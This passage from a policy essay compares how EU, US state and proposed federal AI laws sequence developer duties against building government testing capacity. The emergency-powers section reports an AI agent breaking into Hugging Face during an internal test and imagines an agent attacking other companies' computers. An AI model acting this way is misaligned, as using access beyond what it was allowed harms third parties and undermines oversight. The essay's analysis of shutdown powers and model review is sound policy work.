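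This can be unfair to a well-run airline, which suffers for its government's failings, but it also gives the airline a reason to want a better regulator. AI developers would have the same reason if foreign markets were open only to companies from countries with a competent regulator. A developer that benefited from an underfunded CAISI would then lose foreign sales.

Rating regulators also saves work, because one assessment covers every airline in a country. The saving would be smaller in AI. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so an international body that rated countries would have few assessments to make, and the two most important governments could ignore the results. The body would also need an agreed standard, which aviation has had for decades but AI still lacks.

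### An international AI agency

Several proposals call for certifying countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Trager, Harack and colleagues, suggests an international organisation to do this. National regulators would supervise developers, and the organisation would check the regulators.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check that countries regulate frontier AI properly. Under a separate agreement, countries without a certified regulatory regime could not import the most advanced chips. Governments could apply a similar rule at home, preventing developers that refused oversight from acquiring enough chips for a frontier training run.

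Belfield would build the agency in stages. National institutes would run the first evaluations and develop their network, governments would agree on safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would then begin to monitor compliance and try out inspections. He expects the whole process to take years or decades. This is a sensible way to build capacity, but a willing country that applied early could lose access to chips because the agency had too few inspectors to assess it. Like a national regulator, the agency would need a default rule, such as temporary certification with inspections to follow.

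The plan also depends on chips remaining scarce and necessary. Belfield points out that some steps in making them involve only one to three companies, fewer than supply any of the nuclear goods that governments control. He accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers could build frontier models with less computing power or spread training across many sites. A country that could make good enough chips itself would have less reason to join.

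A smaller group of countries could start with mutual recognition, under which each accepts the others' tests. Rasser's proposal for an American review agency includes a path towards this among allies. The members would have to examine each other's regulators before relying on them, as American and European drug inspectors did. They would also need to keep enough expertise to disagree with each other. Many countries had relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, but after the second crash several grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and European regulators did their own review before letting it fly again.

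Rasser also warns that sudden American restrictions could push foreign customers towards Chinese models. A group that excluded countries while it prepared to assess them could likewise push them towards models from outside the group. A government that waited two years for certification might already have built its public services on those models.

### Developers that would rather stay outside

The comparison with the EU is weakest on the question of who wants admission. Montenegro and Ukraine want to join because membership brings money, trade and security, and they will change their laws and accept inspections for years to get it. MAXCAP found that the EU had no systematic effect on political reform in neighbouring countries that it did not offer membership. An applicant that has to wait therefore has a reason to keep improving, as long as it believes it will eventually get in.

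A long queue to join the EU can discourage a country that wants to be a member. An AI developer, however, may see supervision mostly as a burden. If it can release its models without a licence, it loses nothing when the regulator announces that it isn't ready for new entrants. It has no reason to improve while it waits and might prefer never to be admitted, so a long queue can benefit it.

A national government can require every developer in its territory to come under supervision. The EU can't force a country to join, and neither could an international agency, which would have to offer states something valuable, such as chips or access to markets.

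Developers can also choose between countries. In 2018 Nordea, the largest Nordic bank, moved its headquarters from Sweden to Finland, which brought it under the ECB's larger supervisory system. It wanted predictable rules that matched those of its European competitors, and expected to save €1 billion or more over time, largely in the fees that banks pay towards future rescues. A regime that kept developers waiting without rules or dates would give them a reason to leave for a smaller system.

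## How do current AI laws and bills order the two steps?

Existing AI laws mostly put duties on developers first and leave stronger checks for later. The bills proposed in Congress in late 2026 would let the US government stop a model's release, but they differ on who should test the model and how soon.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of these bills: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. The table lists them with three laws and a narrower bill, the American AI Security Act. A dash marks a point that published summaries don't cover.

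| | Who is covered, and from when | Who tests | Who can block a model | Who pays for the regulator | If the regulator isn't ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, from August 2025 (enforcement from August 2026) | Developers, and the Commission if it chooses | The Commission | The EU budget | Developers release without review |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Developers | No approval step | Developers, through fees | Developers release without review |
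| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors check compliance | — | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers, mostly from 18 months after enactment | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | — | Emergency orders are available almost at once |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | — | Release still needs approval |
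| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Developers that spend heavily on AI research, going by the July version | Independent verification organisations | The government | — | — |
| American AI Security Act | Developers of powerful foundation models | The National Security Agency | The government, until a deadline | — | Developers may release after the deadline |

### Duties first, enforcement later

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers had to document their models, and developers of the most capable ones also had to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including through fines.

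In the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, legislators said they wanted the institutions that would run the Act to be working before most of its rules applied in August 2026, so they scheduled those institutions for a year earlier. They started the duties on general-purpose models early because the technology was changing fast. They didn't explain why the fines should wait, so we can't tell from the text whether the delay was meant to give the AI Office time to hire.

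The year before enforcement was still useful. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, which most leading developers signed, though Meta refused. This gave the Commission a written standard for judging developers before it could punish any of them. It also reportedly sent information requests within four weeks of gaining its new powers. The disadvantage was that a developer could break the rules for a year without facing an immediate fine.

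American states have also started with duties that need few government testers. Tam's *United States* lists their timetables. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, but the state told developers to start registering in November 2026, so its new oversight office should know which companies it supervises before their duties begin.

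These dates would suit a plan to build capacity, but they don't prove that New York or Illinois had one. Companies need time to write safety frameworks and find auditors, and legislators often delay a law for that reason alone. Auditors in Illinois may also not be ready, since California has until January 2028 just to decide how it will recognise private assessors.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should publish safety frameworks. A small office can check whether a company has published a framework, but judging whether the framework is any good takes much more expertise.

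### The readiness test that the EU dropped

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI applications, such as software that screens job applicants, which were due to apply from August 2026. Technical standards were late, and some countries had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules begin six or twelve months, depending on the type of application, after it confirmed that standards and other support were available. If it never confirmed this, the rules would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

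The EU's governments and Parliament kept these last two dates and dropped the test. Companies now know when they have to comply, but the rules will start whether or not the authorities have enough staff. Job applicants and others the rules protect have to wait 16 months longer than the EU originally promised.

The Commission's version improved on OpenAI's undefined "sufficient" capacity for CAISI by setting a final date, so nobody could postpone the rules forever by neglecting the standards. But the test covered tools that would help companies comply, so an authority with excellent standards and no inspectors could have passed it. The Commission would also have been judging work it was partly responsible for.

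Published descriptions of the American bills include no public test of a regulator's readiness. The closest provision is in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would create a testing programme to give Congress evidence before it chooses a permanent system of oversight. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the programme, and companies that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

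The research group MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains that Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days, which could include licensing or a new agency. If the 90-day and 360-day periods both run from enactment, at most nine months of testing would inform that recommendation. The bill would give the government practice in dealing with unwilling companies, which UK AISI's voluntary work can't. But 90 days is very little time to hire the testers, and Congress would not have to act on the recommendation.

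### Who would test under the new bills?

The SAFE AI Act would rely most on the government's own staff. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the plan, which two Democrats and a Republican published on 19 November. The plan would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. According to Hashim and colleagues, under the draft that followed, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

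Testing before internal use would close a gap in many licensing proposals, but it would require many staff. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, four evaluators at each of five companies would cost about $7 million a year. That is 70% of CAISI's annual appropriation, before any spending on computing, standards or staff to check the evaluators' work.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act and, according to Targeted News Service, announced it on 3 December. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That could be an improvement for developers, because an act of Congress would be public, while the administration's current framework is secret.

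The approvals would mean little until the private organisations existed. If setting them up took two years and approval was compulsory from the start, developers would have to wait, as European device makers did for certifiers, unless officials approved models without proper tests.

In September, Schiff had wanted something closer to the SAFE approach. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and said the law should require them everywhere. Such monitors could also give officials evidence about a model before its developer applied for approval.

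The FRONTIER Act also depends on private verification. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. The text of that version, given in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined her. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement.

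ARI complained that the July bill let developers decide whether to release their own dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues say the revised version would let the government block such models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, officials might find it hard to explain a refusal or to show that they had treated two developers alike.

### Does the lack of tests favour private verifiers?

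*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Congress shouldn't just fund CAISI to run the tests, because the tests don't exist yet. It says that the strongest independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, which have to negotiate access to each model, and that licensing private verifiers would attract money and talent to the science of testing.

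Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement reposted by Capitol Releases that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. He prefers competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

The lack of tests seems an equally good reason to fund CAISI, which could develop them itself or pay METR to do it. Private verifiers may still hire faster because they can pay more. But if the government can't yet judge the quality of tests, it will struggle to judge the verifiers, and competing verifiers may attract developers by being lenient. Holding verifiers accountable for real harm would help only if someone could trace the harm to a careless test.

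The American AI Security Act, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would give the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to check AI models for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced the bill on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler. Gottheimer thinks outside testers can help but can't replace the government, because they lack capacity and security clearances.

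A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, which makes this review stronger than the one OpenAI proposed. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The NSA already has people with clearances and a classified test of hacking ability, so it might be ready sooner than CAISI. Its experience with biological weapons is less clear, so the review would probably have to draw on other agencies for that.

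### State laws during the wait

Khan's worry about cancelling state laws too early also applied to the July version of the FRONTIER Act. ARI objected that the bill would have overridden state laws immediately, although the private verifiers would take years to set up. The bill also set no date for returning the states' powers.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that an earlier draft from the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, would have limited its override of state rules to three years and set up a voluntary federal testing programme. Three years might have been long enough to build the programme, but developers could have declined to take part. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were also considering a draft law that would override state rules, impose a duty of care on AI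 companies and let the government block unsafe models.

By December this had changed. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, and Trahan's revision would replace only weaker ones. California's reporting rules could therefore stay in force while federal officials hired staff, which would remove much of the danger. Companies would have to comply with more than one set of rules during that time, but the largest already do.

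### Is 18 months too long?

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. Recent events support their view, since the announcement of Mythos, the order against Anthropic, the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the White House accord all happened within eight months in 2026.

The actual wait would be longer, because Congress hasn't passed the bill. If it passed the bill in July 2027, most of the measures would begin in January 2029. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, since a Republican president would have to sign it. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* notes that Trump has resisted measures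 that could hold the industry back. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce all these bills in January unless Congress passes them within weeks.

On the other hand, 18 months is a tight schedule for the work involved. The ECB needed a year to prepare for supervising banks, and it could borrow thousands of experienced people. California gave its agency nearly 16 months just to write the criteria for private assessors. The SAFE AI Act would require the government to hire evaluators, get them security clearances, write safety standards and agree on how to measure risks that nobody yet measures well.

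If CAISI began with the 43 people that $15 million would pay for and grew by half each year, it would have about 79 after 18 months. If 20 of them worked inside the five largest developers, 59 would be left for everything else. CAISI would still be smaller than UK AISI, though perhaps large enough to make a serious start.

How long a delay makes sense depends on the duty. Embedded evaluators and binding standards probably need 18 months, and standards for recursive self-improvement may need more. Incident reports and published safety frameworks don't need that long, because large developers in California already have to produce them. Congress could apply those duties nationally within a few months, and the reports would help officials decide which tests to develop first.

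If every deadline were 90 days, as in some other bills, the agency would have to copy the developers' own tests or miss the date.

The 18 months would also achieve little unless CAISI had funding from the start. If Congress passed the act but funded CAISI a year later, the agency would have six months to hire everyone. The bill summaries don't identify a secure source of funding for CAISI.

### Emergency powers as a bridge

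The SAFE AI Act would address the danger during the first 18 months by letting the Commerce Secretary order a halt almost as soon as the bill became law. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes this as a targeted power over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" and promises due process for developers.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a similar power in July, in the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's office points to the June order against Anthropic, when the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two models. A law written for the purpose would settle who can give such an order and on what grounds.

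Under the bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. A company would report a covered incident within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

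This requires much less capacity than testing every model, because officials act only when something has gone wrong. The incident report also gives them some evidence to start with. But 15 days is a long time if an AI agent is still attacking other companies' computers.

The bill might also not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, whereas this breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model. An emergency power needs to cover the models that developers use themselves.

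Officials can also use emergency powers badly if they act without reliable evidence, as they may have done against Anthropic. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could face several such decisions before the evaluators arrived. Rasser proposes that emergency orders lapse unless officials justify them in writing by a deadline. This would limit the damage from a mistake and require officials to ask CAISI's existing testers for evidence, though possibly only after issuing the order.

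Emergency powers could make Congress more willing to tolerate a slow regulator. If the Secretary can stop any alarming model, legislators may feel less pressure to pay for testers who would find the danger earlier. But the Secretary can act only after someone notices a problem, and many of the abilities that worry governments, such as helping to design a biological weapon, may go unnoticed until someone uses them.

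### Slowing development while the regulator catches up

Some proposals would slow developers as well as build government capacity. The strictest is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and make companies suspend work on advanced AI until regulators set safety requirements. It would also permanently ban superintelligence.

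This is capacity-first regulation for companies already at the frontier, and it prevents them from continuing their work while the government recruits. But the suspension would end when the requirements were ready, which could be long before anyone could check whether companies met them. If the department never finished the requirements, the suspension could also last indefinitely, even if Congress had meant it to be temporary.

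Anthropic wants a milder slowdown. In its June 2026 framework, it had already accepted that the government could have the power to block releases, and on 30 November Dario Amodei outlined possible legislation in more detail. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he wants compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent tests backed by a government power to block, and embedded evaluators with "employee-like access".

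Amodei also suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Evaluators could examine the model during this time. He says Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Casar replied that a slowdown wasn't enough.

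The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing power and other inputs it uses to develop them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Slower development would let a regulator's existing staff cover more developers. In the earlier example, 100 staff could cover 12 developers instead of ten if each developer produced two models a year instead of three. A simple waiting period would be fairly easy to enforce, since evaluators inside the company could see when engineers started using the new model. A limit on the growth of capabilities would be much harder to enforce, because CAISI would first need a reliable way to measure capabilities.

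A law of this kind could also help Anthropic commercially, since its competitors would have to slow down too. That is a reason to examine the details, but it doesn't make the waiting period a bad idea. If only one company slows down, the government still has to test everyone else's models at the old pace.

### How the bills treat newcomers

The laws and bills mostly use a threshold to define who is covered, and few details are available about what happens when several new developers cross it at the same time.

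Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The extra duties for such models then apply automatically, so a newcomer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office's approval. Established companies did get one advantage, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, whereas newer models had to comply from the start.

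The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered only companies that invested heavily in AI research. Rep. Obernolte's office says this would let smaller innovators concentrate on building technology. It would also limit the number of companies that verifiers had to examine at first. But a company that found a cheaper way to build a dangerous model could stay below the investment threshold.

According to Broadband Breakfast, the AI Kill Switch Act covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and, where a company offers the system to others, if it earned that company at least $500 million in the previous year. Read strictly, this could exclude a new model in its first year, even one from OpenAI, unless officials treated it as a version of an older system.

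Representative Pramila Jayapal would require every AI company to get a charter, as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, which is still a framework, not an introduced bill. A new authority, funded by charter fees, would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would approve larger ones. The fees would give the authority an income that doesn't depend on the yearly budget, but they could be small at first, when few companies had charters and the authority had to hire most of its staff. Congress is also slow, so a company worth more than $1 billion might wait years for a vote.

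The MONITOR Act could favour incumbents if approval applied only to new releases, since their existing models would stay on sale while a start-up waited. Under the American AI Security Act, the start-up would wait at most 60 days. But that Act would also require reviews of substantial changes to existing models, so the largest developers' updates could take up the NSA's time, and the start-up's model could be released without a completed review.
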